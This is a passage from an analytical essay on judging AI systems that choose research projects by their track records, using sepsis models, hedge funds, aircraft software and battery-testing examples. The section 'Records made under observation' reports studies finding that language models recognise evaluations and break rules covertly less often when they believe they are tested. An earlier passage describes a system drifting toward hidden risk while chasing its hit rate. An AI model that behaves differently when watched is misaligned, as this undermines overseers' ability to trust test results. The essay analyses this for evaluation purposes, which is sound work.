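| Second version, the same four systems | 82–92% |

The second version did better than the first at every site, and it performed almost as well on predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. But the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases differed between sites. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would miss many more patients if it used Emory's threshold. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model locally before using it. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

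### Changes in the chooser

A hospital that moves to the second version gets a better model, but what its staff learned about the first may no longer hold. Hatherley calls part of this problem "update opacity", which occurs when experts can't explain why the current version of a system answers a question differently from the previous one.

In his example, a doctor enters a patient's details and gets a diagnosis. After an update, the doctor enters the details of a second patient who matches the first in every relevant way, and the system gives a different diagnosis. The newer answer isn't necessarily better, because extra training data sometimes lowers a model's accuracy, and even the order of the data can affect what the model learns. Tools that explain a model's answers don't help much, since they describe only the version they are used on. If two hospitals each update the system on their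 own patients, they soon have two different systems. Similarly, if two laboratories let a research chooser learn from their own results, neither would still have exactly the chooser whose track record it had relied on.

Developers can measure how much an update disturbs with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Suppose a new version of the battery system would have picked a winner from 30 of the 40 old shortlists, while the old version picked one from 26. The new version might have kept all 26 and added four, which gives a C of 100%. Or it might have missed 10 of the 26 and got all 14 that the old version missed, which gives a C of 16/26, or 62%. The hit rate is 75% either way, but in the second case the staff's sense of when to trust the system is out of date. Hatherley cites experiments in which teams of people and AI did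 much worse after an update, until the people had learned how the new version behaved.

Running a new version on old shortlists is an easy way to start a new record. The laboratory should leave out any shortlist whose results the supplier could have used in training, because it wouldn't be a fair test if the new version had already learned the answers.

Changes can also happen without being announced or approved, as they did at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades by computer model. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled a case against the firm for failing to deal with known weaknesses in its models (SEC, 2025). Employees could alter the parameters that controlled the models' forecasts, and the firm had known this since at least March 2019 but did not fix it until August 2023. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts affected and agreed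 to pay $90 million in penalties.

In September 2025 the SEC brought a case against a former Two Sigma modeller, and prosecutors announced criminal charges. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 he secretly changed at least fourteen models he had helped create, which made them largely copy the forecasts of the firm's other models. He allegedly told the firm that the forecasts were original, and received millions of dollars in extra pay as a result.

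If the allegations are true, checking hit rates might not have revealed the problem, because a model that copies good forecasts will have a good record. But its forecasts add no information, and a firm that thinks it has two independent forecasts may bet twice as much on one. The firm could have found the copying by comparing the models' forecasts, and would have found it sooner from a log of every change to the parameters.

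The battery laboratory could store a digital fingerprint of the system's files with each prediction to show which version made it. If the supplier runs the system on its own computers, the laboratory can't do that, but it could submit the same few old shortlists every month and check whether the answers change more than they normally do between runs.

### Recalculating the record for a new use

Suppose the laboratory wants to use a single, unchanged version of the system on a new agenda. It first has to choose a reference class, the set of past choices it will treat as similar to the next ones. Hatherley points out that a doctor and an AI system can be compared across a whole population, one local community, or only the patients with a particular disease. The result may differ each time, with no obvious reason to prefer one comparison. The laboratory has the same difficulty deciding whether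 a solid cell belongs with all battery projects or only with new materials. Narrowing the class makes the cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them. Whoever picks the class should do so before seeing the hit rates, because otherwise a supplier could try a dozen classes and advertise the one with the best rate.

The next step is to split the record by field. For example, a chooser might have made 200 choices across two fields, while the laboratory's new agenda is mostly in the field where the chooser has less experience.

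| Field | Past choices | Successes | Hit rate | Share of record | Share of new agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 112 | 70% | 80% | 20% |
| B | 40 | 20 | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Total | 200 | 132 | 66% | 100% | 100% |

The record as a whole looks like 66%. Reweighting it to the new agenda gives

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54%

The record has also shrunk. To make the old choices resemble the new agenda, each choice in field A has to count as 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 of a choice, and each in field B as 0.8/0.2 = 4 choices. When some results count for much more than others, statisticians estimate how many equally weighted results would be as informative:

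effective n = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 200² / (160 × 0.25² + 40 × 4²) = 40,000 / 650 ≈ 62

So the 200 choices count as about 62, and the 95% margin of error grows from about ±7 percentage points to about ±12.

The baseline needs to be recalculated in the same way. If experts choosing from the same options had succeeded 60% of the time in field A and 55% in field B, their overall rate would be 59%, well behind the chooser's 66%. On the new agenda, their expected rate would be 56%, slightly ahead of the chooser's 54%. The laboratory would have hired the chooser because of its lead in field A, even though the laboratory was moving away from that field.

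Splitting the record by date tests whether the success rate within each field has stayed the same. Suppose 12 of the first 20 choices in field B succeeded, but only 8 of the last 20. If the decline is real, the expected rate in field B is 40%, and the figure for the new agenda drops to 46%. However, a gap of that size between two groups of 20 could easily be luck. Each further split leaves fewer cases in every group, so the laboratory has to limit itself to the few splits it has reason to think matter.

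Weighting past results cannot help with a field the record doesn't cover, and the battery system's record doesn't cover solid cells. The laboratory needs new evidence, and a pilot is the usual way to get it cheaply.

Hospitals do this with silent trials, in which a model makes predictions that nobody acts on. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of the second Epic model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. From March to August 2024, the model scored adult patients every 15 minutes, but doctors never saw the scores, so no patient was exposed to a bad alert. Over 198,494 visits, it ranked patients correctly between 85% and 94% of the time, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis was used. On one definition, the figure fell from 89% to 75% when the researchers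 counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctors suspected sepsis.

A laboratory can run a silent trial by letting its experts choose projects in the new field as usual while the system records a probability for each. The laboratory should decide beforehand what result would count as a failure. In the example with two fields, 20 more results from field B would make the record worth about 92 choices instead of 62, while 20 more from field A would leave it at 62.

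### Why research is a hard case

A chooser's success in a field can make further success there harder. If the battery system is good at finding additives, the laboratory will soon have used the best ones, and the remaining candidates will be worse. Competitors will read the papers and try similar additives. If several laboratories buy similar systems, they may all choose the same projects, much as the funds of 2007 had all bought the same shares. Reweighting would not detect the resulting fall in the hit rate for additives, because it assumes that the rate within each field stays constant. Splitting the record by date may reveal the fall, but only after some projects have failed.

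A sepsis model is applied to the same illness each time, but research aims at results nobody has had before, and the most valuable directions are often the ones least like anything in the record. The choice of a forty-first additive can be judged against many similar past choices, but getting it right is worth far less than getting the solid cell right. Researchers have tested some AI choosers on later years and on fields outside their training, which gives better evidence than a record from a single field. Still, people may have already explored those fields for decades, while a solid cell of this type may be new to everyone.

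One partial remedy is to group past choices by how unusual they were when the system made them. Someone who doesn't know the results could rate each of the forty picks for similarity to earlier work, and the laboratory could then check the hit rate among the ten least similar. If the system did as well on those as on the familiar ones, that would be some reason to think its skill extends to unfamiliar problems. But ten picks is a small sample, and all of them are additives, so the result may not apply to other kinds of choices.

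### Whether people cope with change any better

The laboratory's experts also learned their trade on liquid cells. If the move to a solid undermines the system's record, it may undermine their judgement just as much, so the move alone is not a reason to prefer them to the system.

The trading results of 2026 are mixed on this point. In late June and early July, the algorithmic funds gave back about 3%, while funds run by human stockpickers lost 2.2%, according to CNA. In July as a whole, several large quantitative funds made money while many of their human-run rivals struggled. News Anyway reports that Situational Awareness, a technology fund founded by Leopold Aschenbrenner, lost 67% that month. Aschenbrenner had made his name with a widely read 2024 essay on AI, so investors could examine plenty of his reasoning. The fund had reportedly borrowed heavily, which would have greatly magnified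 the loss from its error of judgement.

Hatherley considers a version of the same objection, that it is a double standard to worry about unexplained changes in AI systems when human experts also change their minds without saying why. He accepts that human experts can do harm this way. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, official advice to hospitals on protective equipment kept changing for no clear reason, and doctors became confused and distrustful. But he thinks AI systems are the greater worry, because human experts can answer questions about why their advice has changed, rarely change their judgement drastically in response to a little new information, and individually affect fewer decisions.

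The point about scale seems the strongest. If one battery expert misjudges solids, the mistake harms one laboratory, but the same mistake in a widely used system could misdirect a whole industry. The point about answering questions is weaker than it looks, because the journal editors in Gong and colleagues' study agreed so little on what they were judging. People do sometimes notice that a case is unlike those they know, as in Meehl's example of the man with the broken leg. A system might notice too, and the laboratory can check whether the system's probabilities become less confident on unfamiliar projects, and whether they should have.

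The fair comparison is between the system's record and the experts' record on the same unfamiliar projects. If neither has a record on such projects, as with the solid cell, the experts' chemical reasoning matters more than it did with the liquid cells, provided the theory behind it has been tested on solids.

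## Allowing for rare disasters the record does not show

None of the battery laboratory's forty trials ended in a fire, but forty trials are too few to rule out a small risk of one, even if the solid cell is no more dangerous than the earlier ones.

Suppose each choice has the same chance p of ending in disaster, and the choices are independent. The chance that n choices in a row all stay clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

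(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so

p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n = 2.996 / n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, who may be tempted to call an operation safe because none of their patients has died yet. A surgeon with 50 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 6%, but the rate could still be 5%.

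| Choices without a disaster | Upper limit on the disaster rate | Time needed at ten choices a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.5% | 4 years |
| 300 | 1% | 30 years |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 200 years |

The last row matters because an extra 0.15% risk of disaster would cancel the system's lead over the experts if a disaster did a hundred times as much harm as a hit does good.

Treating an upper limit as if it were an estimate, though, leads to odd decisions. If the laboratory assumed that 7.5% of the system's picks would end in disaster, it would never follow the system again. It couldn't follow the experts either, because their clean record is just as short. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine risks, and that it can make comparisons incoherent. A system with 40 choices would look ten times as dangerous as one with 400,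 even if nothing had gone wrong with either.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", which means starting from everything already known about the risk and updating it with the clean record. Pretending to know nothing doesn't work well, because different ways of doing so give different estimates. If the laboratory starts by treating every disaster rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, forty clean choices leave an expected rate of 2.4%. Another standard way of representing ignorance leaves 1.2%. Both are far above 0.15%, so with a record this short, the estimate depends mostly on what the laboratory knew beforehand.

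### What testing could not show about aircraft software

Engineers faced an extreme form of this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this standard would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years. But one failure would not be enough to distinguish a good system from one ten times worse, and a test with reasonable error rates would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

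They then looked for shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from how a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. In an experiment on one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as the number of bugs removed rose from one to six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Another shortcut was to have several versions of a program vote, hoping that they would rarely fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. A laboratory that has several AI choosers vote faces the same problem.

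Testing is much easier in one case, when a system receives few inputs and each test is quick. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month could be tested to the same standard in 16 days if each input took a tenth of a second. A research chooser also makes few choices, but each one takes months to test.

Littlewood and Strigini similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that combining a clean test with other evidence, such as a developer's success with earlier products, supports a stronger claim than either would alone, but that the claim may still fall short of what is needed by several orders of magnitude. By the time of their *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more testing, so more of the remaining doubt concerned whether the simulator was realistic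 and whether the program that marked the answers was correct. They also complained that readers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, when they had only shown how much evidence each claim would need.

The battery laboratory doesn't need to show that its risk is anywhere near as low as one in a billion. But even 0.15% is too low to establish from its track record, so the laboratory would need other evidence.

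### Adding other evidence cautiously

People who assess self-driving cars have developed a method for this, called conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior, a probability for every possible failure rate before the test begins, and few people can honestly supply one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes the conservative alternative, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer.

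Suppose outside chemists screen every pick for fire hazards, and the laboratory is therefore 80% sure that the system's picks carry no risk of disaster at all. It claims nothing about the other 20%. The least favourable assumption puts all of that 20% just above the 0.15% limit, where the danger is too high to accept but as hard as possible to detect. After n clean choices, the laboratory's confidence that the risk is within the limit is

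0.8 / [0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.0015)ⁿ]

Forty clean choices raise the laboratory's confidence only from 80% to 81%. Reaching 95% takes about 1,040 clean choices, roughly half as many as the rule of three requires, or about 500 if the laboratory starts out 90% sure. Its confidence therefore rests much more on the screening than on the record. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) similarly argues that when requirements are extreme, evidence from outside the road tests has to support very strong beliefs before the tests begin.

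A record from different conditions adds even less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves to a new setting. The assessor starts out 80% confident that the car's failure rate is very low and 90% confident in a further assumption that links the new setting to the old one. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 scenarios there will end in failure. Another 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raise this confidence to only about 89.9%, and it then levels off. The laboratory's confidence in the solid will level off in a similar way however many more liquid cells it tests, at a limit set by how sure it is that the two are alike.

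How much detail the record keeps also matters. A car's safety monitor can fail by braking when there is no danger or by not braking when there is. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that if a log counts both as failures without distinguishing them, the conclusions can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the log conservatively. The battery laboratory recorded 14 misses without saying what happened. If one of those cells had started to smoke before it missed its target, the laboratory would have no grounds for calling the record free of dangerous failures.

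Justifying a short period of use takes less evidence than justifying a long one. A new type of airliner may eventually make 100 million flights or more, and a thousand test flights can't show that all of them will be safe. But *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they add to the evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

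The arithmetic for the battery laboratory is similar. If it again starts by treating every disaster rate as equally likely, the chance that the next m choices are clean, after n clean ones, is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After forty choices without a disaster, this gives a 98% chance of avoiding one on the next choice, 80% over the next ten and 51% over the next forty. The laboratory can proceed a few choices at a time, provided it could survive a disaster in any batch and would notice it before starting the next. But a long clean record can also come from a strategy whose losses nearly all come later.

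### How an unskilled manager can match a skilled one

Dean Foster, who helped prove that ignorant forecasters can pass calibration tests, later showed with the economist Peyton Young that unskilled fund managers can also appear skilled. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) uses the example of an invented manager called Oz, who raises $100 million and promises to beat government bonds by 10% a year.

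Oz sells 111 contracts, each paying the buyer $1 million if a particular event with a 10% chance happens during the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. A fair price is $100,000 each, so he collects about $11 million. He puts this and his investors' $100 million into government bonds that pay 4%. If the event doesn't happen, the fund ends the year with $115.5 million and Oz appears to be a gifted investor. If it does happen, he pays the buyers $111 million and his investors have $4.5 million left. On average they have about $104 million, the same as if they had bought the bonds themselves. Oz has a 59% chance of getting through five years without the event happening, and his expected fees over that time are more than $19 million.

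The general result covers any series of returns a skilled manager might produce. Let x be the factor by which the skilled manager beats the benchmark in a given year, so x is 1.1 for a lead of 10%. An unskilled manager whose fund is worth w, in units of the benchmark, can match this lead as follows.

1. Choose an event whose probability is 1 − 1/x. For x = 1.1, that is 9.1%.
2. Sell c contracts that each pay 1 if the event happens, for 1 − 1/x each.
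3. Sell just enough of them that the fund could pay every buyer, which means w + c(1 − 1/x) = c. The solution is c = xw.

The fund now holds xw. With probability 1/x the event doesn't happen, and the manager keeps it all. Otherwise the buyers take everything. The fund's average value is still w, because the manager has no skill. Repeating this for T years gives the theorem: an unskilled manager can produce any series of returns x₁, x₂, …, x_T, none of them below the benchmark, with probability at least

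1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

An unskilled manager can try to match a skilled rival's returns knowing only their size, not how the rival earns them. The probability of matching a lead of 10% a year for ten years is 1/1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%.

An investor who sees such a record should therefore be cautious. Suppose one manager in ten is skilled enough to produce it every time, and the other nine all use the trick. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a manager with this record is skilled is

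0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.386) = 22%

Ten excellent years raise the probability that the manager is skilled from 10% to 22%. It would take about 54 such years to reach 95%. These figures depend on how many unskilled managers use the trick. If only a third of them do and the rest have ordinary results, the same ten years raise the probability to 46%.

Larger returns are much harder to fake. An unskilled manager would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of matching Medallion's 66% a year before fees for 31 years, even after allowing for the interest that bonds paid. The theorem casts doubt on records that are good and steady, as are most of the records a buyer is likely to see.

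Foster and Young point out that a manager who sincerely mistakes a run of luck for skill can expose investors to the same hidden losses as a con artist.

### Why changing the manager's pay does not help

Foster and Young examine the usual proposals for how investors could design a contract that only a skilled manager would accept, and find that none of them works.

Many funds pay the manager a bonus only when the fund rises above its highest past value. The unskilled manager's fund sets a new record every year until it crashes, so this rule withholds no bonus before then. Even if investors held back the whole bonus for ten years, the manager could still expect to profit, because a fund that survives will by then be so large that the bonus makes up for the risk of never getting one. If the fund starts with $100 million, bonds return 5% and the faked lead is 10%, the expected value of that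 final bonus is $43.3 million, on top of the annual management fees.

Making managers put their own money into the fund doesn't deter them either. The trick is a fair bet, so on average they lose nothing on their own stake, and they collect fees on everyone else's. They may also be able to cancel the risk to their stake with trades outside the fund.

A penalty sounds more promising. Suppose the manager has to leave a deposit of $1 with the investors for ten years and loses it if the fund crashes. Measured against bonds, a skilled manager could have turned that dollar into $2.59, and so gives up $1.59 by leaving it there. She will accept the contract only if her fees come to more than $1.59. The unskilled manager has a 38.6% chance of earning the fees and a 61.4% chance of losing the dollar, so he breaks even when

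0.386 × fees = 0.614 × $1

This also gives fees of $1.59. Any deposit large enough to keep him out also keeps her out. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), a later version of the work, extends the result to any scheme meant to reward superior performance, including those that take back bonuses already paid. According to the paper, some measures of performance resist manipulation, but no payment scheme does.

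They conclude that skilled managers have to distinguish themselves by something other than their returns, and they recommend showing investors the strategy and giving them precise, verifiable information about the risks. For the same reason, the battery laboratory can't rely on its contract with the supplier. A promise to pay for any fires is worth no more than the supplier's assets, and a supplier with few assets can promise as much as a careful rival.

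### Long-Term Capital Management

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had a record of this kind, though nobody had set out to fake it. The bond trader John Meriwether started it in 1994 with partners including Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on pricing options. The fund looked for pairs of similar bonds with slightly different prices, bought the cheaper one and bet against the more expensive one. It made money when the prices converged, as they usually did. The gain on each trade was tiny, so by the start of 1998 the fund had borrowed more than $25 for every dollar of its own. It also sold options that would lose money if stock markets became more turbulent, which is close to selling insurance.

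After fees, investors made about 20% in the fund's first ten months, 43% in 1995, 41% in 1996 and 17% in 1997. A dollar invested at the start grew to about $2.83, while a dollar in short-term government debt would have grown to roughly $1.21. By Foster and Young's formula, an unskilled manager would have had about a 43% chance of giving investors the same growth, or somewhat less after allowing for the fees.

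In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its domestic debt, and investors rushed into the safest and most easily sold bonds. The price gaps that LTCM expected to close widened together, and it lost about 44% of its capital in a month. By late September it had lost around 90% since the start of the year. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, fearing that a sudden collapse would damage the whole market, brought together 14 banks and brokers, which put in about $3.6 billion and took control. Most of LTCM's track record had come from years in which these trades rarely lost money at the same time.

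Better explanations probably wouldn't have prevented the LTCM disaster. The partners could explain their trades in great detail, and some of them had developed the theory behind the prices. Outsiders couldn't see the whole portfolio, because each bank knew only about its own dealings with the fund. If they had known the total size of the positions and the borrowing, they could have seen the danger without understanding why the fund had chosen any of its bonds. The battery laboratory may likewise be able to find out how much it could lose by following the system's pick without knowing why the system made it.

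### Which research choices can end in disaster

Oz could hide his losses because he had sold something that might cost him far more than he was paid for it. Most research projects carry no such risk. If an additive doesn't work, the laboratory loses the money and months it spent, and the failure goes into the record with the others.

This is the best reply that a defender of deference can make. If each project costs B, a hit is worth V and the hit rate is h, following the system earns an average of

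hV − B

per project. Since the laboratory can't lose more than B, there is no rare catastrophe for the formula to leave out. The hit rate may still be lucky or out of date, but with enough relevant choices the laboratory can measure everything that matters. A drug company choosing among molecules for laboratory tests, or a university choosing among theorems to work on, is mostly in this position.

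The reply fails when the harm can spread beyond the project.

| Choice | Bad outcome | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Test another additive | The cell is no better | The project's budget |
| Spend ten years on one material | A competitor finds a better one | The programme's budget and the lost lead |
| Build a solid cell behind a blast wall | The cell catches fire | The cell and the test room |
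| Sell the cell because a study found it safe | Cells catch fire in customers' cars | Not set by the cost of the study |
| Find out how to make a virus spread more easily | Someone releases the virus | None that the laboratory controls |

A hit rate is an especially poor measure for research that creates a hazardous capability, as in the last row, because the project is dangerous if it succeeds and the record counts that success as a hit. The same is true of work that makes AI systems better at breaking into computers. The damage may also come years later and through someone else, when nobody is still tracking the results. A chooser could have a perfect record by all the laboratory's written criteria and still have picked a project that the laboratory should never have funded.

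A wrong conclusion about safety does harm only when somebody acts on it, but the harm can then be far larger than the research was. A small study could persuade a company to put a million battery cells in cars. A system that chooses research projects can also contribute to harm by leaving out a project that would have revealed a danger. If 99 out of 100 fire tests find nothing, a system trained to pick projects with positive results will rank fire tests near the bottom, even though the hundredth test might be more valuable than all the projects it picks.

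A system can also take on a hidden risk while pursuing an ordinary target. Suppose battery cells with thinner separators, the films that keep the two electrodes apart, meet the performance target more often but occasionally short-circuit. A system trained on hits and misses will learn to favour thin separators, and its hit rate will rise. If 1% of those picks cause a fire, there is a 67% chance that forty trials will pass without one. The system's behaviour is then much like what Oz did, although no one intended it, and a developer who keeps whichever version has the best hit rate will tend to select for that behaviour.

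The laboratory can prevent many of these losses by deciding separately whether to investigate something and whether to use it. It could follow the system's advice on what to build behind the blast wall, capping the cost of each pick, but require direct evidence about the cell before selling it. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar approach in the British nuclear industry, where, under the guidelines, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed a lower risk had to get it from separate safety mechanisms, so designers did not have to prove that the software was nearly perfect. This works less well for research where the knowledge itself is hazardous, because the laboratory cannot contain a result once it is published.

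### Records made under observation

Each of these calculations assumes that trials and real use carry the same risk. That assumption can fail if a system can detect when it is in a trial. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced the exhaust fumes only while they ran. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which repeating the official test would not have revealed.

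AI systems sometimes recognise tests too, though nobody designed them to. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave language models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83, where chance would be 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that this can change what a model does, since the models they studied were less likely to break rules covertly when they took the situation to be a test.

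Neither study was about choosing research, and a model that recognises a test needn't behave worse outside it. But the laboratory has to distinguish two quantities:

- P(disaster | trial), the risk when the system is making picks for a trial
- P(disaster | high stakes), the risk when a great deal depends on the pick

The rule of three puts an upper limit on the system's failure rate under trial conditions. Even 40,000 clean trials limit the failure rate in real use only if the system chooses the same way there, and the laboratory can't establish that from the trials alone. If the system were choosing additives, the laboratory would see a lower hit rate in real use and could stop following it after losing a few projects. If a choice could end in disaster, the laboratory would have to take that risk many times to collect the record it needs.

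## Judging choices whose results take years

Even when a choice carries no risk of disaster, its results may take so long that nobody can build up a useful record of similar choices. The battery laboratory can run a wear test of 200 charges in a few months, but its customers want a cell that still works after ten years in a car. Stanley Whittingham described a rechargeable lithium battery in 1976, Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991, and Whittingham shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2019. Anyone scoring that choice of direction could have recorded a success after 15 years or after 43.

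### How long research takes to pay off

McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, studied 102 drugs that US regulators approved between 2010 and 2014. They traced each one back to the point when the number of publications about its biological target began to grow rapidly. The median time from that point to approval was 36 years, compared with eight years from the first clinical trial to approval.

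These drugs all succeeded, so they can't show how long a company should wait before giving up. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a study that started with prominent basic findings that had clear medical potential and followed them forward. After 20 years, only a quarter had led to a clinical trial.

Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 studies of how long medical research takes to reach patients. They found that few were comparable, because the studies measured the delay between different events. People often put the delay at 17 years, and one well-known estimate of that length came from adding together delays measured in separate studies.

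Scientists now wait longer for Nobel prizes too. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) reports that 11% of physics prizes before 1940 went to work more than 20 years old, compared with 60% after 1985. Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* gives average waits of 30 years in chemistry and 26 in medicine over the decade to 2023, though the inventors of CRISPR gene editing waited only eight. These figures measure the time until recognition, and some of the wait may be a queue, since a prize can reward at most two discoveries. Becattini and colleagues think it more likely that breakthroughs have become rarer.

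Some papers attract little notice for decades and then a burst of citations. Researchers call them sleeping beauties, and used to identify them with cut-offs for how long a paper had slept and how many citations it then received. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, use a measure without cut-offs. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and add up how far the paper fell below the line:

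B = sum of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line, and the sum runs up to the best year. A paper whose citations rise steadily from none to 20 a year over ten years scores 0. One with no citations until its tenth year, when it gets 20, scores 90.

The scores of more than 22 million papers form a continuous range, so no clear line separates sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. The 15 highest-scoring papers drew few citations for between 46 and 101 years. One is a 1958 recipe for graphitic oxide, which began to be cited heavily in 2007, after physicists had isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. A chooser that had backed the recipe would have looked wrong for about half a century. Experts in the recipe's original field might have kept thinking the choice was wrong even after that, because about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring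 papers got at least three-quarters of their citations from other fields.

However, citations can lag behind use. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper introducing what is now called principal component analysis did not "wake" until 2002, although statisticians had been using the technique for decades. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about one chance in a thousand of becoming a sleeping beauty. A funder that writes off neglected work after five years will nearly always be right, but the few papers it misjudges may be worth more than all the others it writes off.

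Machine learning gives results much faster. The experiments in Jaffe and Sherburn's test and in Wen and colleagues' comparisons typically took a few weeks or less, which is long enough to learn which of two methods scores higher on a benchmark. Finding out whether the better method still matters five years later takes longer, and the benchmark may not help. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which leading systems score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them.

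### When the verdict arrives

It takes about 150 choices to tell a chooser that is right 60% of the time from a coin. If a funder starts r directions a year and each takes L years to pay off, it will have results for n choices after

T = n/r + L

years. With 30 directions a year and a five-year payoff, T is 150/30 + 5, so the verdict comes in year ten.

| Time to payoff | Verdict with 30 choices a year | Verdict with 300 choices a year |
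|---|---|---|
| One month | 5.1 years | 0.6 years |
| Five years | 10 years | 5.5 years |
| 36 years | 41 years | 36.5 years |

Starting more projects shortens only the n/r part of the wait.

AI systems change much faster than this. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports how long each language model has led Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, by Epoch AI's own count. GPT-4 led for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the leader has changed 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

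A funder that starts 30 research directions a year makes about four choices in seven weeks. If it always switched to the leading model, it would have about four choices from each model. By the time the first results arrived, the model that made those choices would have been out of the lead for almost five years.

The index measures general capability, not skill at choosing research, and the funder doesn't have to drop a model because another has overtaken it. It could keep one model for ten years, if the supplier still offered it, but would then have a good record for a system that newer models had long since superseded. It could also combine the records of successive versions. But a new version may choose differently for reasons nobody can explain, so a combined record is better evidence about the developer than about the version now in use.

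A funder that can't wait ten years and judges a chooser on the results so far could be misled, because good and bad results may arrive at different speeds. Morris and colleagues cite a review of clinical trials in which positive results took four to five years to be published, while negative or inconclusive ones took six to eight. Suppose half of a chooser's 30 projects will succeed. The successes take four years, and the failures take six because staff keep trying to rescue them. After five years, the funder will have seen 15 successes and no failures.

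Early results can also understate the success rate, if dead ends show up within weeks and successes need years of work. To avoid both errors, the funder can wait until every project from a given year has reached its deadline, then score all of that year's choices together and count unfinished projects as failures.

### What a gain on a proxy is worth

Most organisations judge a project by a proxy outcome, such as early citations or the wear test, instead of waiting for the payoff. How useful a good proxy score is depends on the proxy's correlation with the payoff, written ρ. This is 1 if the two always rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

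Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and call the proxy X and the payoff Z. If we predict the payoff as b times the proxy, the average squared error is

1 − 2bρ + b²

and this is smallest when b = ρ. So a project that scores d standard deviations higher on the proxy should pay off by about ρ·d more. The rest of a high score usually comes from things that don't affect the payoff, such as an easy test or a lucky sample.

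If the correlation between the wear test and ten-year life is 0.5, and the system's picks beat the experts' picks by 0.6 standard deviations on the test, the laboratory should expect them to win by about 0.3 standard deviations in ten-year life. That advantage is still useful, and the laboratory learns about it years before the ten-year results are available.

The calculation assumes that the new picks got their scores in the same way as the projects used to estimate ρ. A chooser trained to find high scores can break that assumption. Suppose a cell's test score is its true quality plus noise, with variances of 1 and 3. The score then has a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.5 with quality, so a cell scoring 4 points above average should have a true quality 4 × 1/4 = 1 standard deviation above average.

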